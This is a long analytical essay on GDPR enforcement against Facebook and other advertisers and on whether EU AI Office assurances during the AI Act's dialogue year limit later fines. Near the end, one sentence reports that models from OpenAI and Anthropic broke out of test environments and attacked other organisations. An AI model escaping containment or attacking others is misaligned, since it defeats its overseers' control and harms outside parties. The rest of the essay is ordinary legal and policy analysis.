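Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. For Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), this is the Irish regulator, which investigates and writes a draft decision. Other authorities can object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute.

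The GDPR lets a company use someone's data if, among other grounds, they consent and are free to refuse, or the company needs the data to perform a contract with them. An online shop, for example, needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel. Facebook had traditionally relied on consent for targeted advertising. In April 2018 it updated its terms of service to describe a "personalized experience" that included ads. When the GDPR began to apply, Facebook treated this description as part of its contract with users, who had to accept the new terms or stop using Facebook.

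noyb argued that this was forced consent under another name. It cited an Austrian survey in which 64% of users took the new terms to be a request for consent. At most 2.5% thought they had made a contract that obliged Facebook to show them interesting advertisements or to do research with their data.

Facebook (2018) replied to the Irish regulator's inquiry in September with a submission and a covering letter. In the letter, it said that "detailed direct engagement" with the regulator before the new terms, "spanning 10 meetings", had covered many of the issues in the inquiry. It added that it had not materially changed its approach to compliance since then.

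Facebook did not claim in the letter that the regulator had approved its approach. According to noyb's *Overview over Cooperation between Irish DPC and Facebook*, the company came closer to that claim two months later, when it told a court in a separate case in Vienna that it had developed its legal framework "after extensive consultation" with the Irish regulator. This does not establish that the regulator agreed, because a company may consult a regulator at length and then ignore its advice.

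### What the documents establish

In an open letter to Europe's authorities, noyb (2020) wrote that it was "under the impression" that the regulator and Facebook had cooperated on the switch. It argued that the regulator could hardly impose a dissuasive penalty on a company for following the regulator's own advice. Later, noyb (2021) stated as fact that the two had agreed on a way around the GDPR.

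*Statement from DPC regarding allegations made in media publications* (2021) gives the Data Protection Commission's own account of its meetings with Facebook. The DPC said it held them between late 2017 and March 2018, as it did with many other organisations, to hear about Facebook's preparations and give high-level, non-binding feedback. It denied approving, negotiating or jointly developing Facebook's position, and said officials discussed the contract basis only to probe the company's reasoning. One meeting took place at another EU authority's offices with several authorities present, which makes a secret pact less likely, at least at that meeting.

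The regulator was less accurate about Facebook's submissions. The Data Protection Commission's *Schedule* (2021), a procedural document attached to its draft decision, states that the covering letter contained the only reference to these consultations. But noyb's open letter quotes two more from the same submission. In one, Facebook mentioned a white paper on consent that it had given the regulator in July 2018. In the other, it wrote that its legal bases "were subject to consideration" in the earlier talks. These passages show that officials and Facebook discussed the disputed question, but not what the officials said about it.

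Minutes of the meetings could settle much of this dispute. In its reply to the regulator's preliminary draft, noyb complained that the regulator was still withholding its memos of them. Outsiders are left to choose between a campaigner's inference and the regulator's denial, although the secrecy does not prove that officials approved anything. Publishing a short note after each meeting, with the topics and any advice given, would have protected an honest regulator from the accusation.

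The drafting of Europe's joint guidelines on the contract basis lends noyb's suspicion some support. The Irish regulator proposed the guidelines in 2018 and became the lead drafter. noyb later obtained drafts under freedom-of-information rules. The authorities' names were blacked out, but noyb identified the Irish regulator partly from a comment that began "The Irish DPC is concerned". The October 2018 draft used social networks as examples and took a broad view of what a contract could cover. Another authority objected that this "reduces the GDPR to a pro forma instrument".

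noyb called this lobbying on Facebook's behalf. Silicon Republic reports that four members of the European Parliament complained to the EU's justice commissioner that Ireland was seriously hampering enforcement. The regulator called the allegation "utterly untrue". It said that its position drew partly on common-law principles of contract, and that it rewrote the draft once it saw that most authorities disagreed.

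Both sides therefore accept that the regulator argued for a position its colleagues rejected, and it did so while it had yet to decide noyb's complaint on the same question. The regulator may have already held this view, or Facebook may have persuaded it. Kwak's theory of cultural capture would predict persuasion, but the documents fit either explanation. They fall well short of meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

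The regulator also answered the charge of bias by pointing out that it kept consultations separate from inquiries, and the investigator separate from the decision-maker. Separating advisers from enforcers is a sensible safeguard, but it did not extend to Helen Dixon, then Ireland's only commissioner, who headed the whole organisation and signed the final decision herself.

### How €59 million became €390 million

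In October 2021 Ireland's regulator sent its draft decision on Facebook to the other data protection authorities. According to the law firm Hunton's *Irish DPC Draft Decision Permits Facebook to Rely on Contractual Necessity*, the regulator considered personalised advertising a core part of the service, so Facebook could use its contract with users as the legal basis. The regulator found that Facebook had explained this legal basis badly and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. For Instagram, it proposed a fine of at most €23 million.

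Authorities from ten countries objected in each case. According to its *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023), the European Data Protection Board ruled in December 2022 that the advertising was not necessary for the contract and that Meta had therefore used the data unlawfully. It also found the proposed fines too low to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Ireland had to fine Meta €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, and order it to comply within three months.

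The legal question was open enough for honest disagreement, and authorities from most countries had not objected. The size of the fines is harder to explain by honest disagreement. Of the €210 million Facebook was fined, €60 million was for lacking a legal basis, a breach Ireland had not accepted. The other €150 million was for poor transparency, a breach Ireland had found itself and thought worth a fine of at most €36 million.

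Dixon's final decision incorporates the Board's ruling, so anyone who looked only at the total fine would mistake it for tough Irish enforcement. She calls the essential facts "simple and not in dispute" and treats the case as a question of law, so the regulator had not spent four and a half years uncovering how Facebook worked.

The Irish Times' *Data commissioner did not investigate Facebook with 'due diligence'* (2023) reported that the Board also criticised the investigation itself. Ireland's regulator had not examined Meta's use of sensitive data, such as information about health or political views, so the Board ordered a new investigation. The regulator announced that it would challenge this order in court, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta fined €390 million over GDPR breaches* (2023). It argued that the Board had no power to make it open new lines of inquiry. RTÉ reported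 that the EU's General Court dismissed all three of the regulator's cases, in a judgment that McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System* dates to 29 January 2025.

The dispute over Meta's use of personal data continued after the fines. In April 2023 the company changed its legal basis from contract to "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if its interests outweigh the user's. Norway's authority urged Ireland to impose a temporary ban. According to Whitaker, of the law firm Mills & Reeve, the Board issued an urgent decision that October instructing Ireland to ban the practice. This was almost five and a half years after the original complaint.

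The €390 million fine equalled less than six days of Meta's 2022 revenue from Europe. How much Meta gained by not asking for consent is unknown, because it could still have earned money from less personalised advertisements. But the gain was probably larger than the fine, so the fine would not have deterred a company from delaying in the enforcement game described earlier.

### A grace period with limits in France

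In June 2019 the CNIL announced a plan to tighten its rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. Its 2013 guidance let a site treat visitors who kept browsing after seeing a notice as having agreed to advertising cookies. The GDPR's stricter definition of consent no longer allowed this, and in July the CNIL withdrew the 2013 guidance. It gave companies about a year to adapt, during which it would not punish them for still following the old rule.

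The tolerance covered only one practice and did not protect companies that had never asked visitors for consent. The CNIL would continue to check that sites asked before placing advertising cookies, remained usable for people who refused, and let people easily withdraw their consent.

Two digital rights groups, La Quadrature du Net and Caliopen, asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to strike down the CNIL's grace period. They argued that an authority could not suspend rights that EU law gave to individuals. The court rejected the challenge in October 2019, holding that the CNIL had wide discretion over when to punish and could consider that companies needed time to adapt. It upheld the grace period partly because the CNIL could still enforce the other duties and act against especially serious breaches.

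The CNIL had planned to end the tolerance six months after publishing detailed recommendations, which were due in early 2020. The pandemic and a second court case delayed the recommendations until October 2020, so the deadline became 31 March 2021. Even during the extension, which might have led companies to expect another, the CNIL punished conduct that the tolerance did not cover. In December 2020 it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million, mainly for placing advertising cookies before visitors had consented.

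The CNIL began sending formal notices within two months of the deadline, and by January 2022 it had taken nearly 100 corrective measures over cookies. It then announced fines of €150 million on Google and €60 million on Facebook because their users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. It later fined Microsoft, Apple and TikTok, and in September 2025 it fined Google another €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million.

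France is the clearest example of early tolerance that did not last. However, its data protection authority, the CNIL, could prove cookie breaches more easily than most other breaches, because an official can open a website, see which cookies it places and count the clicks needed to refuse them. The CNIL's method of tolerating breaches at first and enforcing the rules later would therefore transfer best to the duties in the AI Act that officials can also check mechanically.

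### Findings without penalties in Britain

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) started with stronger findings than the CNIL. The findings concerned real-time bidding, in which automated auctions decide which advertisement a visitor sees. These auctions run while a web page loads. The site sends potential bidders information about the visitor, which may include their location and the topic they are reading about. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group and Michael Veale, an academic at University College London, complained to the ICO in September 2018.

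In June 2019 the ICO reported that companies in online advertising auctions were using sensitive data unlawfully because they had not obtained explicit consent, and that many relied on legitimate interest where the law required consent. A single visit to a website could expose someone's data to hundreds of organisations. The ICO gave the industry six months to change and promised to review progress afterwards.

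The talks produced some changes. Google said it would stop telling bidders which content category a page belonged to, and the industry's trade association agreed to write guidance. In January 2020 the ICO warned that companies that had ignored the chance to reform should expect it to use its wider powers. In May it suspended the investigation to avoid putting undue pressure on businesses during the pandemic, and in September it closed Killock and Veale's complaint. It resumed the investigation in January 2021, but six years after the report it had fined nobody over the auctions.

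Killock and Veale asked a tribunal to intervene. In November 2021 the Upper Tribunal ruled that judges could make the ICO handle a complaint properly but could not review the outcome in this kind of case. Britain had left the EU's data protection system by then, so no European board could overrule the ICO.

The ICO told the whole industry that it knew about the breaches, set a deadline and then let the deadline pass. This kind of inaction does the most damage in the earlier calculation of how companies judge a regulator. The pandemic excuses some of the delay, but not several years of it.

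A later ICO campaign went better. In November 2023 it wrote to 53 of Britain's most visited websites whose cookie banners made it hard to refuse advertising cookies, gave them 30 days to comply and threatened to name those that did not. By the end of January, 38 had changed their banners and four more had promised to do so within a month. The ICO had asked each company for one visible change, which it could easily check. Reforming real-time bidding would have required hundreds of companies to change a system they all relied on, which is much harder to achieve by letter.

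### Staff, procedure or national interest?

Early meetings with companies may explain weak enforcement, but the most common alternative explanation is a shortage of staff. In 2019 the ICO had more than 700 employees, the CNIL about 215 and the Irish regulator about 140. The ICO did the least about advertising of the three, despite having the most staff. The Irish regulator had the heaviest load for its size, since it supervised many of the world's biggest technology companies and received 7,215 complaints that year.

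Lack of staff could explain why Ireland was slow, but not why, after three years of work, the regulator proposed only a quarter or less of the eventual fine for a breach it had found. Luxembourg's even smaller authority fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021 over targeted advertising. It had reportedly first proposed about $425 million, still many times what Ireland proposed for Facebook three months after the Amazon fine. Amazon challenged its fine in court.

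Cross-border procedure explains some of the gap between France and Ireland. The CNIL could act alone in fining Google in 2019 because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data, so Ireland was not the lead authority. The CNIL can also enforce the rules on cookies alone, because they come from a separate directive outside the one-stop shop. It was slower when it had to work with other authorities. It fined Criteo, a French advertising company, €40 million in June 2023, more than four years after the first complaint.

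In the Facebook case, however, most of the delay came before the other countries became formally involved:

| Stage of the Facebook case | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to final investigation report | May 2018 to April 2020 | about 23 months |
| Final report to preliminary draft | April 2020 to May 2021 | 13 months |
| Preliminary draft to draft for other authorities | May to October 2021 | 5 months |
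| Objections, Board ruling and final decision | October 2021 to December 2022 | 15 months |

The regulator spent about 40 of the 55 months on its own steps, although nobody disputed the facts. This was partly because, under Irish procedure, an investigator wrote a report and Dixon then assessed the material again. noyb also complained that the draft reports on WhatsApp and Instagram came out more than ten months after the Facebook report, even though most of their text matched it. Similar complaints produce similar reports, but the overlap makes the delay hard to explain.

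The one-stop shop also corrected Ireland's leniency. Without it, Meta would have kept using contract as its legal basis for processing personal data and paid at most €59 million. The British case shows that leaving the one-stop shop does not make a regulator quicker to punish.

The most plausible rival explanation for Ireland is national economic interest. Ten corporate groups, most of them foreign multinationals, pay more than half of the country's corporation tax. noyb compared the meetings with Facebook to the private rulings that some EU governments had used to let investors avoid tax. After leaving office, Dixon said that other regulators sometimes raised Ireland's tax regime in their meetings, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU data meetings sometimes ‘politicised’* (2025). Her remark confirms that colleagues were suspicious, but not that tax influenced her decisions.

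The evidence on state bank supervisors and their local economies makes the suspicion reasonable. But Luxembourg also depends on foreign companies, and Amazon is one of its largest private employers. Ireland later proposed much larger fines, although its economy still depended on the same companies.

### Ireland's later fines

By 2025 Ireland had imposed more in GDPR fines than any other country. The total is a poor measure of its regulator's own willingness to punish, because the European Data Protection Board or other authorities forced it to raise several of the fines.

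| Case | Highest fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, advertising (2022) | €59 million | €390 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the US (2023) | No fine | €1.2 billion |

These four cases led to fines of about €1.8 billion, of which Ireland had proposed at most €109 million, or 6%. In the largest case, the Data Protection Commission (2023) found that Meta had unlawfully kept sending data to the United States after a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Its draft decision ordered Meta to suspend the transfers, which was a severe measure. The regulator thought that also imposing a fine would be disproportionate, but the Board disagreed.

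A general reluctance to impose large fines explains Ireland's early draft decisions better than a bargain with Facebook at the ten meetings does. Ireland proposed low fines for Twitter and WhatsApp as well as Facebook, and the Twitter and WhatsApp cases did not concern Facebook's legal basis for advertising.

Its later record is different. In March 2022 the regulator fined Meta €17 million over a series of data breaches. German and Polish regulators objected, but the authorities resolved the matter among themselves for the first time, as reported in The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta fined €17m by Irish Data Protection Commission*. Since then it has imposed much larger fines to which no other authority objected:

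- €265 million on Meta in November 2022, after someone collected and published the details of hundreds of millions of Facebook users
- €310 million on LinkedIn in October 2024, over targeted advertising
- €251 million on Meta in December 2024, over a security breach in 2018
- €530 million on TikTok in May 2025, over transfers of data to China

These fines total more than €1.3 billion. The Data Protection Commission opened the investigations behind the December 2024 fines on its own initiative, without needing a complaint, according to its *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*. The LinkedIn case is the most similar to Facebook's because it also concerned the legal basis for targeted advertising. This time the Irish regulator found the breach and set the fine itself.

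Ireland's early leniency therefore did not last. The change began after the Board overruled Ireland's regulator on WhatsApp in July 2021, which suggests that pressure from other authorities was at least part of the cause. Irish officials may have adopted the other authorities' view of the law, or they may have proposed fines that would survive an objection. Companies can expect tougher treatment in either case, but it would outlast the Board's supervision only if officials had changed their view of the law.

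The Board did much of what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted from a third party. It had access to the file and could act when the lead authority would not, and its members understood the law as well as the Irish officials did. It also had no stake in Ireland's relationship with Meta. If the AI Office proposes too small a fine on a developer, no equivalent body can overrule it, although a developer that thinks its fine is too large can go to court.

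Critics found a new reason for concern in October 2025, when Niamh Sweeney, a former head of public policy for Facebook in Ireland, became one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners. Makkai and Braithwaite's nursing-home study is reassuring about officials' earlier careers, and two other commissioners now share the decisions. The regulator would still be wise to record who takes part in any decision about Meta.

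### Talking to AI developers

Since 2023 the Irish regulator has held another series of dialogues, with companies that want to train AI models on Europeans' data or offer chatbots in Europe. It can threaten them with much stronger sanctions than it could before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the regulator said it had not received an assessment of the privacy risks. Google launched Bard there a month later, with clearer information and more controls for users.

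Meta planned to start training its language models in June 2024 on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked Meta to wait, and the company agreed without a formal order, although by then it had good reason to take an Irish request seriously. According to Law360's *Meta delays EU AI launch after Irish DPC intervenes* (2024), Meta said it was disappointed but still highly confident that its approach complied with European law.

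The Irish regulator then asked the Board for an opinion on AI training before settling the matter itself. In December 2024 the Board answered that legitimate interest could justify training in some circumstances, depending on the safeguards. The regulator had its colleagues' view before it responded to the company. It had also consulted them in 2018, but it defended its own reading of the law against theirs for months.

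Meta began training in May 2025, eleven months late. The regulator listed the company's changes, including clearer notices, a longer warning period, a simpler form for objecting, and measures to remove identifying details from the data. It also required Meta to report by October on how well the safeguards worked. A court in Cologne found in a preliminary assessment that the training was probably lawful and refused a German consumer group's request to stop it.

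The dialogue gave users better information and an easier way to refuse, but Meta kept the legal basis it had wanted from the start. noyb still argued that Meta should have asked people to opt in. Whether the outcome counts as successful persuasion by the regulator or a concession to Meta depends largely on whether the training was lawful, which a preliminary ruling cannot settle. Outsiders can at least see what the regulator obtained, because it published the list.

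The talks with X went badly. X began using European users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok in May 2024, while it was still discussing the plan with the Irish regulator. It didn't offer users a way to opt out until July, and some got the option later than that. When X refused to stop, the regulator asked the High Court in August for an urgent order, a power it had never used. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had collected between May and the start of August. In September X made the commitment permanent, and the regulator dropped the case.

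The regulator went from talking with X to taking it to court within about three months of the training starting, whereas it had taken more than three years to produce a draft decision on Facebook's advertising. It used the upper part of the enforcement pyramid early, because X would not wait, and got a binding promise. But X paid no fine, and the court never decided whether the training had been lawful, so companies could conclude that the worst consequence of starting without permission is having to stop.

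The regulator returned to the question in April 2025, when it opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' posts to train Grok. It opened another inquiry in February 2026, after users had made Grok produce sexualised images of real people, including children.

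## Do a regulator's assurances limit what it can later punish?

A company facing a fine may argue that the regulator had already accepted its conduct. Facebook hinted at this when it cited its ten meetings with the Irish regulator. AI providers could make a stronger case, because the European Commission put some of its assurances in writing. EU law sometimes lets an assurance block a penalty, but the courts apply a strict test, and most of what providers heard during the dialogue year probably does not meet it.

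### Two versions of one promise

The Commission promised, in different words on two question-and-answer pages, to presume the good faith of companies that signed the Code of Practice but did not carry out every commitment immediately.

The European Commission wrote on its general page about the Code that the AI Office would not consider such companies to have broken their commitments and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The promise covered the year from 2 August 2025, after which the Commission would enforce every duty with fines. This wording was still on the page when the Commission last updated it on 20 July 2026.

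On its page about signing the Code, the European Commission (2025) wrote only that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider the commitments broken, and it did not mention violations of the Act. The Commission explained that the Code was new and that some measures, such as the cybersecurity measures for the most capable models, take time.

The difference matters because only the Act is legally binding. The Commission can be as lenient as it likes about the voluntary Code, but on the general page it also seems to promise to overlook breaches of the Act.

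The guidelines of July 2025 are more formal and less generous. In them, the European Commission confirmed that the duties already applied and warned of fines for providers "not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026. It did not address a company that broke the law over the winter but corrected the problem by July 2026. The natural reading is that such a company would escape a fine, but the Commission did not promise this.

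The guidelines give a firmer assurance about models already on the market before August 2025. Providers need not retrain these models to undo past actions if that is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be disproportionately burdensome. They must disclose and justify each case. Because the Commission is interpreting what the duty requires, a company that relies on this assurance can argue that it never broke the law.

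### The test for a legitimate expectation

Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, an assurance binds an EU authority only if it gives "precise, unconditional and consistent information" and comes from an authorised and reliable source (Nordic Procurement Enforcement, *Legitimate expectations*). The assurance can take any form, so even a spoken remark could count.

The assurance must also be compatible with the law, so an official cannot validly promise that a clear statutory duty does not apply. A promise not to fine is easier to defend, because under Article 101 the Commission "may" impose fines, which means it can also choose not to.

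Courts also consider what a sensible company would have believed. According to VATupdate's *Good things to remember about the EU principles* (2020), the Greek VAT case *Elmeka* means that a taxpayer should not pay interest or penalties if a reasonably prudent business would have relied on the tax authority's opinion and believed the authority was competent to give it.

A regulator's informal public statements can limit its later enforcement. In 2006 the European Commission told members of the European Parliament that a Spanish tax break was not state aid. It later decided that the tax break was unlawful aid, but let companies that had relied on its answers keep the benefit. Deutsche Telekom, a competitor, challenged this and lost in 2018. *Can Answers to Parliamentary Questions Entail Legitimate Expectations when Commission Decisions Cannot?* (Dekker, 2020) examines the judgment. A statement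 on a Commission web page could plausibly have a similar effect, although the Deutsche Telekom case concerned repayment of aid, not a fine.

The Court of Justice has also held that the Commission limits its discretion when it publishes rules on how it will use that discretion. In a 2005 judgment on a cartel of heating-pipe makers, the Court said that departing from such rules could breach the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations, but that companies cannot count on fines staying at their previous level.

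The table applies the test to the Commission's statements and to an unrecorded remark by an official.

| Statement | Precise? | Unconditional? | Authorised source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General page: "will not reproach" | Fairly, though it does not mention past breaches after the year ends | Only for signatories, during the first year | Yes |
| Signing page: "not necessarily" | No | No | Yes |
| Guidelines: fines for providers not compliant on 2 August 2026 | Yes on the date, but not on earlier breaches | No, since the Commission assesses each case separately | Yes |
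| Remark in a meeting that a plan is "reasonable" | No | Usually unclear | Depends on the official's role |

Only the general page comes close to meeting the test, and a company relying on it would still have to explain why it ignored the more cautious wording elsewhere. Because the test requires consistent information, the contradiction is more likely to hurt the company, though it could argue that the Commission should not benefit from contradicting itself. On any reading, the page gives no protection for a breach that continued after 2 August 2026, because the warning about fines is in the same paragraph.

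A friendly relationship with a regulator does little to limit what it can later punish. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative", based on his firm's work as a representative of providers. That may explain why companies expected leniency, but a cooperative tone is not a precise assurance about any particular breach.

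### When the advice comes from the wrong source

In *Schenker*, the Court of Justice considered a price agreement between companies that had taken more care than most to check that it was lawful. Schenker and 30 other freight companies belonged to an Austrian group that agreed prices for combined rail and road shipments. In 1996 the Austrian Cartel Court declared the group a "minor cartel", which Austrian law allowed, and a specialist law firm agreed. The Commission inspected freight companies in 2007, and the Austrian competition authority later sought fines. A court in Vienna found that the companies were not at fault.

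The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, as its press release *Judgment in Case C-681/11* (2013) explains. Only precise assurances from the competent authority can create a legitimate expectation, so a lawyer's advice cannot. The Austrian decision could not create one either, because national authorities have no power to declare that conduct complies with EU competition law, and the Austrian authority had looked only at Austrian law.

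The companies had also argued that they could not be fined because they were not at fault. EU competition law, like Article 101 of the AI Act, allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. According to Solicitors Journal's *Ignorance is bliss*, the Court held that a company that misunderstands the law is still at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive.

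That reasoning may be harder to apply to AI. Companies that agree on prices know that they are restricting competition, whatever they think of the law. A provider may honestly not know whether its model security is "adequate", because experts disagree about what that requires. It would have a much weaker excuse if its own engineers had warned of gaps in its security.

Sanchez-Graells (2013), in *CJEU gives blow to competition lawyers*, objects that companies may stop paying for legal advice if it cannot protect them. He would have let sound advice count in a company's favour, especially alongside a serious compliance programme. But the Court's stricter rule does stop companies from shopping for a lawyer who will approve what they already want to do. European Law Blog's *The principle of fault in EU competition law* (2013) raises the concern that the judgment also ends individual guidance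 from national authorities. A dialogue period carries the same risk, because a company gains less from asking officials for advice if it can never rely on the answer.

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A letter from a national AI regulator would therefore not protect a provider, just as the Austrian decision did not protect Schenker. Explanations from the independent experts who drafted the Code would not help either. AI Office officials do work for the Commission, but a junior official has no obvious authority to promise that the Commission will not impose a fine.

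### How American law differs

American courts are even less willing to hold the government to its officials' words. The legal doctrine of estoppel stops a party from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. In 1947 the Supreme Court ruled against Idaho farmers because published regulations excluded their wheat from coverage, even though a government insurer had accepted it as insurable. In 1990 it denied a retired Navy welder a disability benefit that he had lost by following a personnel office's outdated advice. The Court noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed, but it declined to rule that such a claim could never succeed.

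The US Supreme Court is particularly sceptical of spoken advice. In a 1984 case about Medicare payments, it observed that officials think harder about advice when they have to put it in writing.

Companies have more success arguing "fair notice", the principle that the government cannot punish someone who had no reasonable way of knowing what the law required. In 1995 a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of a rule on disposing of toxic chemicals, but cancelled General Electric's $25,000 fine because the company could not have foreseen that interpretation. An AI provider could not claim that it lacked notice of the 2 August 2026 date, which the Commission had announced repeatedly. The argument might succeed if the AI Office punished a provider for lacking a safeguard that nobody had said was necessary.

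### Could a provider that fell short be fined?

Suppose a provider signs the Code and releases a model with systemic risk at the start of September 2025. The model lacks one of the Code's security measures until the end of July 2026. At a meeting in autumn 2025, with nobody taking minutes, the provider tells an AI Office official that it plans to install the measure by the following summer, and the official calls the plan reasonable.

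The Commission would first have to show that the company broke the Act. Skipping a measure in a voluntary code does not prove this, because another safeguard may have protected the model adequately.

Even if the Commission proved a breach, it probably could not fine the company, because Article 101 did not apply until 2 August 2026, after the breach had ended. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed, and EU courts apply the same principle to competition fines. No court has yet applied it to the AI Act, but the company would have a strong case without relying on the official's remark.

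Suppose the company doesn't install the measure until the end of December 2026. The Commission can fine it for the period since August, because the official called the plan reasonable but promised nothing about fines, and the company did not keep to the plan.

The size of the fine would depend partly on the date from which the breach is counted, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider its duration. At an illustrative €1 million a month, the fine would be €16 million counting from September 2025 and €5 million counting from August 2026. The company would argue for the later date and should have the stronger case. In *Rohlena v Czech Republic* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights allowed a new criminal law to cover the earlier part of a continuing offence, but the earlier acts in that case were already crimes, whereas the company's omission in 2025 was unlawful but carried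 no fine.

The Commission would also have to consider the company's commitments under the Code. The Commission's guidelines refer to commitments a company has "implemented", which would exclude the missing measure. But Article 101 of the Act, in the Commission's online edition, refers to commitments "made", and the Act prevails over the guidelines. Even so, the company would be unlikely to get much credit for a commitment it broke.

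The official's remark could reduce a fine, although it does not prevent one. In competition cases, the Commission's fining guidelines list authorisation or encouragement by public authorities as a mitigating circumstance. The company could argue by analogy that the remark made its delay less blameworthy, at least until the summer deadline in its plan. Its voluntary disclosure of the gap to officials would also help. Article 101 sets no percentage for any of these reductions.

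The company would be much safer with a letter from the Commission stating that it would not fine the company for lacking this measure before 1 January 2027. That assurance would be precise, written and authorised, and arguably within the Commission's discretion under Article 101. But rivals without such a letter could complain of unequal treatment.

### Evidence and time limits

A provider may struggle to prove what an official said. Under the procedural rules the European Commission adopted in July 2026, a provider can see its file only after it receives preliminary findings. It then gets the documents mentioned in those findings. A few outside lawyers and technical experts may see most of the rest under strict conditions. The right of access excludes the Commission's internal documents, which would probably include an official's own notes of a meeting. A careful provider would therefore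 keep its own minutes and ask the official to confirm them in writing.

The same rules give the Commission five years to impose a fine. The period starts when the conduct takes place or, if it continues, when it stops. The five years restart if the Commission formally requests information, requests access to a model, invites a developer to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings, but the total usually can't exceed ten years. In the example with the breach that ended in December 2026, the Commission would have until December 2031, or December 2036 if it kept restarting the period.

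The list of steps that restart the limitation period does not mention technical compliance dialogues. The list is not exhaustive, but a step must serve an investigation or proceedings, and informal advice does not obviously do so. Officials who talk to a company informally for years may therefore run out of time to punish it. Inviting the company to a structured dialogue, however, gives them another five years.

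These rules cover models. On 12 October 2026, the Commission published a separate draft for AI systems it supervises directly, such as those a company builds on its own model. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft contains a similar five-year period, which six kinds of investigative step would restart, and gives companies access to the file only through outside advisers. Consultation closed on 9 November.

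### How a promise becomes binding

The binding commitments that can end a structured dialogue under Article 93(3) of the Act are more reliable than informal assurances. They give the provider formal assurance that the matter is closed and give the Commission a promise it can enforce.

Under the wording in the European Commission's online edition, this procedure covers only measures to reduce a systemic risk at EU level, so a provider could not use it to settle a copyright dispute. It was also unavailable during the dialogue year, so anything a company promised then remained informal unless the Commission later made it a binding commitment.

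The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, if the measures do not work, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Providers release new versions so often that the last condition could matter a great deal.

In 2009 Microsoft settled an EU competition case by making a binding commitment to offer Windows users a choice of web browser. It failed to show the choice to millions of users between 2011 and 2012, and in March 2013 the European Commission fined it €561 million. Because the commitment was binding, the Commission only had to prove that Microsoft had broken it and did not have to prove the original competition case.

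Fining a company for breaking a binding commitment may be harder under the AI Act than under competition law, which expressly allows such fines. Article 101 of the Act lists failure to comply with a measure that the Commission "requested" under Article 93 as a ground for fines, but does not mention a commitment that the company offered. The Commission could argue that breaking the commitment infringes the Act, or it could reopen the case and formally request the same measure, which would take longer. For AI systems, Article 75b, which legislators added in July 2026, likewise provides for reopening a case when a company breaks its commitments.

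Binding commitments are therefore useful only if the AI Office insists on them. Christoph warns that if the Office's first structured dialogues produce vague assurances without legal force, providers will conclude that it is reluctant to confront them. A commitment to "strengthen security" would be hard to enforce even after a formal decision, unlike a commitment to install a named measure by a fixed date.

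### Is it more lawful to announce tolerance?

Almost every regulator ignores some breaches, since none has the staff to pursue them all. Lawyers disagree about whether a regulator should announce this in advance.

The case for announcing what a regulator will tolerate rests on equal treatment and judicial review. Every company can then see the terms, rivals can object to them, and a court can decide whether the regulator has gone too far. France's highest administrative court could review the grace period for cookies because the regulator had published it, and it upheld the policy partly because of its limits. Unannounced tolerance is hard to challenge, and it favours companies with enough contacts to find out what the regulator is ignoring.

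The opposing argument is that a regulator may drop individual cases but has no right to suspend a law the legislature has passed. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 condemned the Crown for suspending laws without Parliament's consent. On this view, a public promise of tolerance is worse than silence because every company can take it as permission to break the law for now. If officials say nothing, they can still judge each case on its facts, and companies have nothing to rely on.

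American law gives this argument some support. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a particular case. It left open whether they could review an agency's express general policy if it was so extreme that it amounted to abandoning the agency's statutory duties. An agency that announces its tolerance may therefore face a legal challenge that a silent one would avoid, though silence does not make the tolerance lawful.

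The objection is weak against the Commission's promise for the dialogue year. Legislators had withheld the power to fine until August 2026, so the Commission was not suspending a penalty it could have imposed. It also stated that the duties still applied and said when its tolerance would end. The promise is easier to criticise for favouring signatories, because a company that had not signed could have had the same security gap but not the same assurance.

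Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had less room to make such promises. It can still say it will try dialogue before using its formal powers, which is an ordinary choice of priorities. But if it made a new announcement that it would ignore a whole class of breaches, it would need a clear justification and an end date, because this time the Commission, not the legislature, would be withholding penalties.

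## What the EU AI Office's dialogue year produced

By early December 2026, four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies but had not announced a fine. It was also assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. The record is short, and most of the dialogue that preceded it was private, but the public evidence is enough to check some predictions by supporters and critics of early dialogue.

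### What officials and providers talked about

The Commission has described the technical compliance dialogues only in outline. Its FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls dialogue a first tool of choice and says the dialogues aim to improve how providers of the most advanced models assess and reduce systemic risks. It names no company and gives no example of a practice that changed.

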